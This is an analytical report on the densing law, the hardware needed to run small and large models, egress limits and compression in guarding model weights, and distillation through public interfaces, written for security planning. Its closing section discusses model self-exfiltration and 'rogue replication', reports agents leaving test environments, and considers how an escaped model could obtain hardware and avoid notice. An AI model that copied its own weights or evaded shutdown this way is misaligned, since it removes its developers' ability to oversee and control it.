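Benchmark tuning probably makes the densing law's rate too high. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly to avoid this, but they noted that many developers now mix material similar to instruction-tuning data into the initial training, which inflates some models' scores.

The fit also uses only the densest model at each date, which favours models whose density was overestimated by chance. Suppose measurement error typically shifts a density by a factor of 1.5. The best of 20 equally good models will look about 1.3 times as dense as the best of 5, because there are more of them. That is less than half a doubling, so this effect can distort the rate over a few months but is too small to explain a thirtyfold rise.

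The choice of reference models matters more as models improve. A reference model trained on one trillion tokens cannot get its loss below b × D^(−β), however large it is. As a real model's loss approaches that limit, the size of its equivalent reference model goes to infinity, and below the limit its density is undefined. Small gains in score therefore produce increasingly large gains in density near the limit. Changing the benchmark avoids this problem but means that earlier and later results can't be compared directly. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August and 20 in November, presumably because the index had become harder.

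A single rate also hides differences between abilities. Li found no such gain for stored facts, so the law can describe at most the procedural part of a task.

### Why the trend cannot reveal a floor

Written as a required size, the densing law is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/T)

where N₀ is the size needed today and T the halving time. The formula never reaches zero, but it passes every size above zero. Ten years of halving every 3.5 months would reduce 27 billion parameters to 1.3, and no network with one parameter can write software. The formula has to fail somewhere, yet nothing in it indicates where.

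More data would not help much until the floor is close. Suppose the true curve has a floor F:

N(t) = F + (N₀ − F) × 2^(−t/T)

| Years from now | No floor | Floor of 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 billion | 2.60 billion |
| 2 | 233 million | 332 million |
| 3 | 22 million | 122 million |
| 10 | 1.3 parameters | 100 million |

After a year the two curves differ by less than 4%, far too little for any benchmark to detect. They separate clearly only when the required size has fallen to a few times the floor. A slowdown would also not prove that a floor is near, since developers might have lost interest in small models.

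### Using the trend in an estimate

A planner can still use the trend by assuming a range of rates and projecting only a short way ahead. The table starts from an ability that takes 27 billion parameters today. The middle rate is close to the one found for the Gemma models when a match was required on every test. The last column uses the upper end of Li's interval for stored facts.

| Months ahead | Halving every 3.5 months | Halving every 7 months | Stored facts, fastest plausible rate |
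|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.2 billion | 14.9 billion | 20 billion |
| 12 | 2.5 billion | 8.2 billion | 15 billion |
| 24 | 0.23 billion | 2.5 billion | 8.3 billion |
| 36 | 0.02 billion | 0.76 billion | 4.6 billion |

The first two columns differ by a factor of about 3 at one year and 35 at three years. Beyond a year or so, the result depends mainly on the assumed rate, so it is better to repeat the estimate every few months than to extend it. Someone guarding weights should plan for the fast column, because overestimating the required size would leave smaller dangerous models unprotected. Even the fast column does not account for sudden gains from post-training.

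Before relying on a rate, the planner should fit it to models released before a cut-off date and check how well it predicts later ones, preferably on questions written after those models were trained. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a more robust way to fit such a trend in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026, they fitted a curve that levels off to a high quantile of the scores. A high quantile depends less on one lucky model than the maximum does. Their curves relate scores to training computation, so a planner would have to refit them using parameter counts. Regular checks need not repeat the full evaluation, since Zhang and colleagues could nearly reproduce their results with about 20% of the evaluation budget.

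The knowledge floor limits how long this trend can continue. The tables on the workshop's reference shelf contain 30 million bits, so storing them takes at least 8.3 million parameters at the cautious figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. Starting from 27 billion parameters, the trend would reach that size after about 41 months at the fast rate and 82 months at the slow one. It would probably fail earlier, because the model also needs parameters for the skill of using the tables.

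Shrinking models would reach the floor much sooner on a task that draws on very broad knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate for the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks was 14 billion bits, which would fill 3.9 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each. If a task required all of that knowledge from memory, the fast trend would reach the floor in about ten months. The 2.5 billion parameters it predicts after a year would be too few unless the model could look some of the knowledge up.

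## From size to hardware, with a worked estimate

Whoever has the file also needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model, and the machine must read that memory fast enough to answer at a useful speed. A short formula gives a good estimate of each requirement.

### How much memory a model needs

memory = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + context cache

The first part is the file size. The context cache holds numbers that the model has already computed for each token of the text so far, which saves computing them again for every new token. Each layer that keeps a cache stores two lists per token, called keys and values, so

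cache per token = 2 × layers with a cache × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Qwen3.8-27B, the model that Kim compressed to 2.5 bits, keeps a growing cache in only 16 of its 64 layers, according to the model card from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each of those layers has 4 key-value heads of size 256. At 2 bytes per number, storing both keys and values takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token. The cache would be four times as large if all 64 layers kept one.

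The median context in DeepSWE, the benchmark of long software engineering tasks, is 92,000 tokens, which take up 6.0 gigabytes. The model's full window of 262,144 tokens takes up 17.2 gigabytes.

| Bits per weight | Weights alone | With 92,000 tokens | With the full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 60 GB | 71 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 19.5 GB | 30.7 GB |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 14.4 GB | 25.6 GB |

Compressing the weights does not shrink the cache. With 2.5-bit weights and a full context window, the cache is twice the size of the weights. Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve it, and Kim plans to quantize it so that long contexts fit on 16-gigabyte cards. Files labeled "4-bit" tend to be larger than you would expect from the table. One common 4-bit file of this model is 16.8 gigabytes, or nearly 5 bits per weight, and Unsloth recommends 17 to 19 gigabytes of total memory for 4-bit versions.

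A mixture-of-experts model needs room for all its parameters. A small part of the network, the router, picks different experts for each token, and nobody can tell in advance which ones a text will need. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, an open programming model, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Each of its 60 expert layers has one expert that is always active and 384 others, from which the router picks 8. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, so the selectable experts have about 1,015 billion parameters in total. Moonshot stores these at 4 bits with a scaling number for every 32 weights, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight, or 571 gigabytes in total. The other 11 billion parameters stay at 16 bits and add 22 gigabytes.

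The predicted total of 593 gigabytes is close to what one user reported. On the discussion page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.7-Code*, the user described running the model across two Mac Studio computers with about 277 GiB of weights on each, or about 595 gigabytes in all.

### How fast it can run

To produce one token, a processor has to read every weight it uses for that token, plus the context cache. For a single user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so

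highest speed in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read its memory, limits how fast a model can generate tokens. A top gaming card reads about 1,792 gigabytes per second. At that bandwidth, with 92,000 tokens of context, Qwen3.8-27B can generate at most 30 tokens per second at 16 bits, 92 at 4 bits or 124 at 2.5 bits. The 16-bit version would need more memory than a gaming card has.

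For each token, Kimi K2.7 Code reads 12 gigabytes of chosen experts and 22 gigabytes of everything else, which together make up about 6% of its 593-gigabyte file. A dense model of the same size would have to read the whole file, so the two Mac Studios could produce fewer than 3 tokens per second. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes the same difference in smaller models. Dense models with 70 billion parameters read about 40 gigabytes per token at 4 bits, which limited a fast laptop to 8 to 12 tokens per second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, can run faster because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token.

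The next table compares the formula with measured speeds. The first row comes from a user's post on the discussion page of Qwen's model.

| Model and machine | Read per token | Predicted ceiling | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, "4-bit" file, Apple M4 Pro | 16.8 GB | 16 tokens/s | 11.8 | 73% |
| Same model, 2.5 bits, RTX PRO 6000 card, 4K context | 8.7 GB | 207 tokens/s | 99 | 48% |
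| Same file and card, 64K context | 12.7 GB | 141 tokens/s | 77 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, two M3 Ultra Mac Studios | 17 GB on each | 49 tokens/s | 20 | 41% |

Real speeds were between 40% and 75% of the ceiling. The formula is better at predicting how much a longer context slows generation. Going from 4K to 64K tokens adds 4 gigabytes of reading, which should take 2.2 milliseconds per token, and Kim measured an increase of 2.9 milliseconds. The formula is less reliable for the speedup from compression. Kim's 2.0-bit file is a third smaller than the 3.0-bit one but runs only 26% faster, probably because some of the work per token, such as unpacking the compressed weights, does not shrink with the file.

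Software can also exceed the ceiling by producing several tokens each time it reads the model from memory. In speculative decoding, a small add-on predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. On the M4 Pro, a version that used this method produced 38 tokens per second when counting to 200, twice its ceiling of 19, but only 20 when listing rare French words, which are hard to predict. In a different program, the same technique made the model slower.

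The formula leaves out the time needed to read the prompt. Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that arithmetic speed, rather than memory bandwidth, limits this stage. The two Mac Studios read about 286 prompt tokens per second, and their software did not save the cache between turns, so the model had to reread the whole conversation each time. At that speed, rereading a context averaging 46,000 tokens for each of the roughly 150 tool calls in a DeepSWE task would take nearly seven hours. Saving the cache would remove most of that delay without new hardware.

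### When the model does not fit in fast memory

A machine can keep part of a model in slower storage, a technique called offloading. The time per token is then the sum of the reading times for each kind of storage.

Suppose someone runs the 54-gigabyte version of Qwen3.8-27B on a 32-gigabyte gaming card and puts 26 gigabytes of weights in the computer's ordinary memory, which can be read at about 90 gigabytes per second. The 28 gigabytes on the card take 0.016 seconds to read and the other 26 take 0.29 seconds. The maximum speed falls from 33 tokens per second to about 3, even though more than half of the weights are on the card.

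Disks are even slower, but a mixture of experts makes them usable because the machine only has to fetch the chosen experts. Among the examples Willison (2026) collected in March, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 ran at about 1.7 tokens per second on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, and a 397-billion-parameter model ran at 0.6 tokens per second on an iPhone.

Kimi K3 is a more extreme case. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026). On the discussion page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the developers of a program called WASTE reported running the model on a 64-gigabyte MacBook Pro at about 0.33 tokens per second. Each token requires about 17 gigabytes of expert weights from a disk that reads 12.78 gigabytes per second, so the disk alone limits the speed to 0.75 tokens per second. With an external USB drive, one token took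 13 seconds. WASTE also re-encodes the expert weights from 4 bits each to about 3, so the laptop runs a somewhat degraded copy of the model.

A disk-based system like this can answer a short question overnight, but it is too slow for long agentic tasks. WASTE processes prompts at 0.47 tokens per second, so it would need more than two days to process the median DeepSWE context once.

### What the hardware costs

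The prices below are approximate, and all except the Mac Studio's predate the 2026 memory shortage. Epoch AI gave the gaming card's price in August 2025, and the company Pinggy reported the price of the Mac Studio, which Apple announced in August 2026.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 17 Pro) | 12 GB | about 75 GB/s | $1,099 (2025) | 27 billion parameters at 2 bits, with a short context at best |
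| Laptop (MacBook Pro, M4 Pro) | 24 GB | 273 GB/s | $1,999 (2024) | 27 billion at 2.5 bits, with 92,000 tokens |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | under $2,500 (2025) | 27 billion at 2.5 bits, with the full window |
| Desktop (Mac Studio, M5 Ultra) | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | from $5,499 (2026), more for 512 GB | A trillion at 3 bits |
| Server (eight H100 cards) | 640 GB | 26,800 GB/s in all | roughly $300,000 (2023) | Kimi K2.7 Code as released |

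A gaming card also has to be installed in a computer. Unsloth's smallest version of Qwen's 2.4-trillion-parameter model takes up 397 gigabytes, compared with 4.9 terabytes at 16 bits, and would fit on the largest Mac Studio. A model compressed that far may not keep its abilities.

Memory chips became scarce in 2026, so most of these devices probably cost more now than listed in the table. But the shortage does not affect machines that people already own, and anyone can rent a server by the hour. Planners would therefore be unwise to count high memory prices as a safeguard.

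### A worked estimate: 40% of DeepSWE

Solving about 40% of DeepSWE tasks is a harmless example of a demanding, practical skill. The question is how small a file can be and still let a model solve at least 40% of unseen tasks like those in DeepSWE. The model gets one attempt and three hours per task, with a command line and the project's code but no internet. Its builder may use any training method and any amount of computation.

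According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's tasks come from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch, and a program checks the behaviour of each solution. Running out of time or context counts as a failure. The tasks must be "unseen" because otherwise a file of stored solutions, smaller than half a megabyte, could pass.

The demonstrated size is 8.4 gigabytes, the size of Kim's 2.5-bit file, because that file solved 41% of the tasks and the 2.0-bit file solved only 29%. With one attempt at each of the 113 tasks, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the 2.5-bit file's true rate could be a little below 40%. A rate near 40% is more credible because the uncompressed model scored 42.2% in Qwen's test.

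Proof alone gives almost no lower limit on model size. The known circuit bounds are far too weak, and no theorem gives a minimum size for a model that can do software engineering. The counting bound helps only if we can say how many bits of knowledge the task needs.

Nobody has measured how much knowledge DeepSWE requires, so these figures are assumptions. The model has access to the project's code and often to the source of the libraries the project uses. It still has to store information about five programming languages, common commands and enough English to process the task description. A low estimate is 20,000 separate items at 50 bits each, or 1 million bits. A high estimate is 500,000 items at 200 bits each, or 100 million bits.

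| | Low estimate of knowledge | High estimate of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed | 1 million | 100 million |
| Smallest file by the counting bound | 0.13 MB | 12.5 MB |
| File at 3.6 bits of knowledge per 16-bit parameter | 0.56 MB | 56 MB |

The last row uses the cautious measured capacity of a parameter, so it depends on an empirical regularity as well as on the assumed number of bits. The estimate for the smallest file runs from 0.56 megabytes, which would fit on a floppy disk, to 8.4 gigabytes, a factor of 15,000. With the high estimate of knowledge, the factor is still 150.

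At the upper end, the model needs 14.4 gigabytes of memory for a median task and 25.6 for the longest. A 32-gigabyte gaming card has enough memory for every task, and a 24-gigabyte laptop has enough for at least half. Even if the model wrote all 92,000 tokens of a median context itself, it would finish in three hours at 8.5 tokens per second. The laptop can generate at most 19 tokens per second, and at 40% to 75% of that speed it would generate between 8 and 14. It might be just fast enough if it reads prompts quickly and somebody adapts Kim's software, which works best on one generation of Nvidia cards.

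At the lower end, the weights would fit in almost any device with a processor, but the cache that holds the context might not. Even Qwen3-0.6B would need about 10 gigabytes of cache for 92,000 tokens. To do this work on a cheap phone, a tiny model would have to store its context in much less memory.

| Input | Plausible range | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 2 to 3 | Factor of 1.5 in file size |
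| Knowledge per parameter | 2 to 3.6 bits | Factor of 1.8 in the floor |
| Length of context | 92,000 to 262,144 tokens | Factor of 1.8 in memory at 2.5 bits |
| Knowledge the task needs | 1 to 100 million bits | Factor of 100 in the floor |
| Parameters for the skill itself | Unknown, up to about 27 billion | Most of the gap between floor and demonstrated size |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of parameters needed for the skill. The floor leaves them out because nobody knows how to measure them, and two experiments give only rough hints. *nanoswe depth32 260812* describes a model trained from scratch only on records of software agents at work, without any general text. It solved 8.47% of the tasks in its test, far below 40%, which suggests that some of the skill can develop without broad knowledge. *mini-coder* reports that a model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on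 such records, matched gpt-oss-120B on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark easier than DeepSWE. That makes it plausible that a model well below 27 billion parameters could be enough for DeepSWE too.

The estimate also depends heavily on the pass mark. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists results for 32 models, from 42.2% to 79%. Kimi K3 scored 68.5%, and its released file is 1.42 terabytes. A smaller open model may score as high, but an estimate for a 40% pass mark can't be used for a 70% one.

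The demonstrated size is the safer starting point for planning, with an allowance for progress. If the required number of parameters halves every 3.5 to 7 months, a file of 0.8 to 2.6 gigabytes could be enough in a year. This assumes that smaller models also keep their abilities at 2.5 bits, but so far quantization has usually harmed smaller models more than larger ones.

### Common errors in estimates

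- Counting active parameters as memory. The 32 billion parameters that Kimi K2.7 Code uses for each token would take up 18 gigabytes at 4.5 bits and fit on a gaming card. The whole model needs 33 times as much memory.
- Ignoring the context cache. Kim's 8.4-gigabyte file fits on a 12-gigabyte card and would pass a short test there. It would run out of memory partway through a typical DeepSWE task, and a tester might wrongly blame the model.
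- Treating one benchmark as the capability. Qwen's model card gives Qwen3.8-27B 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, ahead of 53.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, the small model trails by 30.8% to 40.0%. Even the programming comparison is uneven, because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model but used the officially reported score for Opus.
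- Taking today's smallest model for the minimum. Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, solved only 13.3% of DeepSWE tasks, so better training tripled the score without adding parameters. Compression also improved within months. When Qwen3.8-27B came out in August, the makers of the app Atomic Chat wrote on Qwen's discussion page that every version below 10 gigabytes degraded fast, and that they would not run their own 8.5-gigabyte file. In November, Kim's slightly smaller file matched the original.

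## What minimum size means for protecting weights

A developer can cut off someone who misuses a model through an account, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. In April 2026, contractors at some of Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained a key that gave them access to several of its models for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, reported that a leading model had already leaked irreversibly at least once, and possibly twice.

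The size of the weights helps the defender. A list of passwords leaves a network in seconds, but the largest models take up terabytes. A developer can therefore set an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the secured computers per unit of time. Then

time to move the weights ≥ size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

If a model takes up 4 terabytes and the connection can carry only 100 gigabytes a day, copying the model out takes at least 40 days. This holds even if an intruder controls every computer behind the connection, as long as the intruder cannot change the limit. The limit does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the developer also needs guards and rules about devices.

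### Model size and daily traffic

The weights of most current frontier models probably take up between 1 and 10 terabytes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic referred to "multi-terabyte model weights". Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight and 6 terabytes at 16 bits. Kimi K3's released file is 1.42 terabytes.

The limit has to leave room for the answers customers pay for. Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output, at roughly 4 bytes of plain text per token, its models produced about 13 terabytes a day. Split evenly across ten data centres, that would be 1.3 terabytes each. Traffic has grown since then, so 1 to 10 terabytes a day per data centre seems plausible now.

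These two ranges are the same, which is a problem for the defender. A limit just high enough for uncompressed text might let an attacker copy out a whole model in about a day. In practice it would take longer, because customers' answers already use most of the allowance and the developer would notice if they stopped arriving. But the limit has to be above average traffic to handle busy hours, and an attacker could use the spare capacity.

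Speech and video require a higher limit on outgoing data than text does. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes, while half an hour of speech at 32 kilobits per second takes up 7.2 megabytes, or 240 times as much. A developer that offers voice conversations could keep its limit low by sending only text out of the secured area and turning it into speech elsewhere.

### Compressing the legitimate traffic

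The defender can lower the limit without turning customers away by compressing their text before it leaves the secured area. Ordinary compression software shrinks English text to about a third of its size. A language model can compress it much further because it can predict the text. If the model gives the next token a probability p, a good code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for it. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. A second copy of the same model outside the secured area makes the same predictions and recovers the text exactly.

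On real chatbot conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model compresses text to about 18% of its original size. Choosing a version fine-tuned for the topic of each conversation reduces this to about 10%. The small model has to run on both sides of the boundary, but each run takes about 7% of the arithmetic per token that a model like Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, needs. A data centre that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day could then lower its daily limit on outgoing data from 1 terabyte to about 100 gigabytes, so copying the weights out would take ten times as long.

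Further savings come from changing what the customer receives. When a model rewrites its answers to mathematics and programming questions as briefly as possible, the text shrinks to about 3% of its original size. A more extreme scheme sends only ten yes-or-no answers, which a weaker model outside uses to correct its own attempt. This is too unreliable for a commercial service. With Anthropic's Haiku outside and Opus inside, it fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that Haiku had got wrong on easier tests, but only 7% to 38% on harder ones.

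### Which size belongs in the formula

Lossless compression shrinks model weights much less than it shrinks text. It reduces the 16-bit weights of Llama 3 only by a factor of about 1.5. If a thief needed an exact copy, this limit would favour the defender.

But a thief may not need an exact copy. A somewhat damaged model may still have the dangerous ability, and the thief can retrain it later to repair some of the damage. The size of the file that the developer runs is therefore too generous a figure for a security plan. A safer version of the formula is

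time ≥ number of parameters × fewest useful bits per weight ÷ 8 ÷ permitted rate

Kim's 2.5-bit file is 6.4 times smaller than the 16-bit original and matched it on long software tasks without repair. Engineers have therefore already gone well beyond a factor of 4. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a test model with 1.5 billion parameters about sixteenfold with little loss after retraining.

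The table applies these factors to a model with 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits per weight. The last column uses RAND's suggested limit for strong protection of 5% of the size of the weights per year.

| Weights shrink by a factor of | Data to move | 1 TB a day (plain text) | 100 GB a day (compressed text) | 200 GB a year (5% of the weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 TB | 4 days | 40 days | 20 years |
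| 4 | 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days | 5 years |
| 16 | 250 GB | 6 hours | 2.5 days | 15 months |

If the defender compresses the text, stealing the weights takes 10 times as long, but an attacker who compresses the weights could cut that time by a factor of 16. With both, the theft could take 2.5 days, less than the 4 days in the first row, where neither side compresses anything.

The loss is more serious than it looks from the number of days, because the limit is meant to give the developer time to notice a theft. Brown and colleagues assume that monitoring has a fixed chance p of detecting a theft on any given day, so the chance of detecting it within T days is 1 − (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, the developer has an 87% chance of noticing within 40 days, 40% within 10 days and 12% within 2.5 days. The real chance of detection would vary from day to day, but a developer can use the formula to see whether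 lowering the limit or improving monitoring would help more.

It is unclear how far the sixteenfold result applies to frontier models. Larger models have mostly lost less from quantization than smaller ones, which suggests it might carry over. Brown and colleagues also expect that larger models can be compressed further, but their evidence for this is how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not what the compressed models can do. They judged their test model mainly on general knowledge and text prediction. Those scores may be poor predictors of performance on long practical tasks, where compressed models can fail even if they do well on short tests.

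How much a weight file can shrink also depends on its starting precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1 is a factor of 16, but Moonshot AI already releases most of Kimi K2.7 Code at about 4.5 bits. Shrinking that file sixteenfold would leave less than 0.3 bits per weight, far below what the small-model result supports. A planner should therefore multiply the number of parameters by an assumed number of bits per weight, instead of dividing the current file size by 16.

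One bit per weight seems a sensible planning assumption for a model whose theft would be very harmful. It may prove too pessimistic, since nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model still works well after such compression, and repairing the damage would take a lot of computing power. But a thief who wants only one ability might need even less data than this assumes, because they may not need the whole model.

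### What RAND recommends

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of AI companies, and described five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5.

Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders. It keeps the weights in a few central places and lets no more than 20 people copy them. It also limits how fast any one customer can get answers. RAND estimated that even at 100 tokens per second, getting all the weights out would take months. By the formula it would take far longer, since 100 tokens per second is only about 35 megabytes of text a day. But the limit applies to each customer separately, so it doesn't restrict the total.

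Level 4, meant to protect against most operations by leading state-backed groups, limits the data sent over every connection to the outside. RAND wants hardware to enforce this, such as cables that cannot carry more data than the limit allows, because an intruder may control the software. It gives 5% of the size of the weights per year as an example, but says that setting the figure accurately needs more research. The right figure depends partly on how far a copy can be shrunk, as the table shows. At 5%, an exact copy takes 20 years to send out, but a copy shrunk sixteenfold takes 15 months. Keeping the 20-year margin would require a limit of about 0.3% a year.

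A limit that makes copying the weights take fifteen months may still be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched the cyber skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier. If open models stayed that close behind, anyone could download a similarly capable model before the copying finished. The limit would be too loose for a capability that others took years to reproduce.

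A bigger difficulty is that a limit of 5% a year leaves very little output for customers. For the 4-terabyte model, the limit is 0.55 gigabytes a day, while the data centre in the example sends out 100 gigabytes a day even after compression. RAND allows the protected unit to be anything from a single device to a whole data centre, so the limit could apply to each server instead. A server that writes 10,000 tokens per second produces about 3.5 gigabytes of text a day, or 0.35 after compression, which is just within the limit. But hundreds of such servers would hold copies of the same weights, and their allowances add up, so the 20-year figure applies only if an intruder cannot get into many of them.

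The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to business. They may have had different services in mind, since a tight limit would disrupt a research cluster that sends out little data much less than it would disrupt a public chatbot.

At level 5, weights that are not serving customers stay on a completely isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching this level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach it. Much of the work has to start years before a developer has a model that needs this protection, because the developer cannot quickly replace its buildings and hardware.

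### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic has published more about its egress limits than most developers have about theirs. It introduced the limits with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them as preliminary. Anthropic aims to lower them until even someone who has significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights out unnoticed. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

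The limits were still in place in 2026, when both of that year's risk reports listed them among ten notable controls, alongside a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. In February, Anthropic said that the limits make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than its long-term aim. None of these documents gives the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many days the limits would delay a theft. The August report also contains caveats about six of the ten controls, but rud.is notes that Anthropic blacked out the caveats and did not identify the six controls.

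These protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic says they are not designed to stop states that target it with newly discovered flaws, or insiders with access to systems that handle the weights. It adds that no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to stop those attackers.

Anthropic also runs its models on other companies' computers, and an egress limit in one data centre does not protect a copy in another. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the companies that host them, and that Anthropic had promised protection even against corporate spies at those companies. The August report supports part of this concern because, as rud.is describes it, Anthropic expects protection to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

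### Smaller models and smaller secrets

Most developers sell smaller models alongside their largest one, and these are much easier to steal. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed as in Kim's work, takes up 8.4 gigabytes. At 100 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy it out in two hours. At 200 gigabytes a year, stealing an exact copy of the 4-terabyte model would take 20 years, but stealing this smaller one would take only about 15 days. A developer that keeps several models behind one limit should therefore base the limit on the smallest model whose theft would be dangerous.

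Smaller models in the same family may also have weaker protection. In February 2026, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but did not require them for the less capable Haiku 4.5. It makes sense to base this decision on capability rather than size, but whether a small model needs the stronger safeguards can change quickly. If the size needed for a given ability halves every 3.5 to 7 months, then within a year a developer could offer that ability in a model 3 to 11 times smaller. The time needed to move the model's weights out under the same transfer limit would fall by the same factor.

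Sometimes the secret is only a small addition to a public model. Fine-tuning can store its changes in an add-on file of 10 to 200 megabytes. A team that normally sends out 5 gigabytes a week would need an egress limit of at least 0.7 gigabytes a day, and at that rate the add-on could be sent out in 20 minutes to 7 hours. Knowledge of how to train a model can be smaller still, and it can leak in ways that an egress limit doesn't cover. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give away some of these methods.

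### Copying abilities through the public interface

A competitor can also obtain part of a model's ability without its weights, by distilling the model through its public interface. This needs far less data than the weights contain. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts an attempt as a successful attack if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and they clearly improve another model at tasks such as programming, cyber offence or biology. If each transcript had 50,000 tokens, 10,000 transcripts would total 2 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the text that the data centre in the example sends out every day. An egress limit cannot prevent this, because it has to let the model's answers through.

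Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three other AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Both the numbers and the attribution come from Anthropic, which competes with all three. Anthropic calls distillation itself a legitimate and widely used method, so its complaint is about permission and access. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) again lists distillation among the kinds of misuse the company stopped. The only misuse in that report that involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class, was a distillation case.

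Distillation usually harms the original developer less than theft of the weights would, because the student keeps only part of the teacher's ability and somebody still has to pay for its training. The developer can also make the original model's answers less useful for training. Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens much of what Fable 5 writes between tool calls. When Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts, they improved clearly less on programming and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust".

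Earlier distillation experiments suggest that hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. A student model trained to use websites completed only about a fifth fewer tasks when it learned from the teacher's actions without the reasoning. RAND recommends that developers monitor all accounts together for distillation and block it, which requires distinguishing it from heavy but legitimate use.

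Anthropic's August report, as rud.is summarises it, predicts that the incentive to steal weights will grow as stricter customer checks and distillation defences close other routes to a model's capabilities. A developer that restricts access through its public interface therefore has reason to lower its egress limit at the same time.

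## What minimum size means for models that copy themselves

Someone who steals a model usually already has computers, money and a bank account. A model that copies its own weights out of its developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration, would have to obtain all of these itself. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR introduced the term "rogue replication" in 2024 for autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

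### What an escaped model needs

A model that copies itself has to move its weights, obtain hardware, keep that hardware running and paid for, and still be capable enough to do something that matters.

How hard it is to move a model's weights depends directly on their size, and an egress limit slows a model as much as it slows a human thief. But a model with open weights doesn't have to get past such a limit, because its weights are already public. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent downloaded the weights from the internet instead of copying them from its own machine. An agent that runs unnoticed on its developer's own computers doesn't need to move its weights either. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small deployment of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents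 had left their test environments.

A model with more parameters needs more hardware, which costs more to rent. Being smaller does not help a model open an account with a cloud provider, because the provider's identity check is the same. A model that uses other people's machines without permission pays no rent but has to avoid notice, which is probably easier if it needs little memory and power.

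However, a smaller model can usually do less. If a single model has to do everything, it must be large enough for the hardest part, and copying itself is the easiest. The Slammer worm of 2003 spread to tens of thousands of computers with 376 bytes of code, but it could not earn money, adapt to an unfamiliar system or change its behaviour when administrators blocked its traffic. We can therefore infer almost nothing about danger from the minimum size for self-copying alone.

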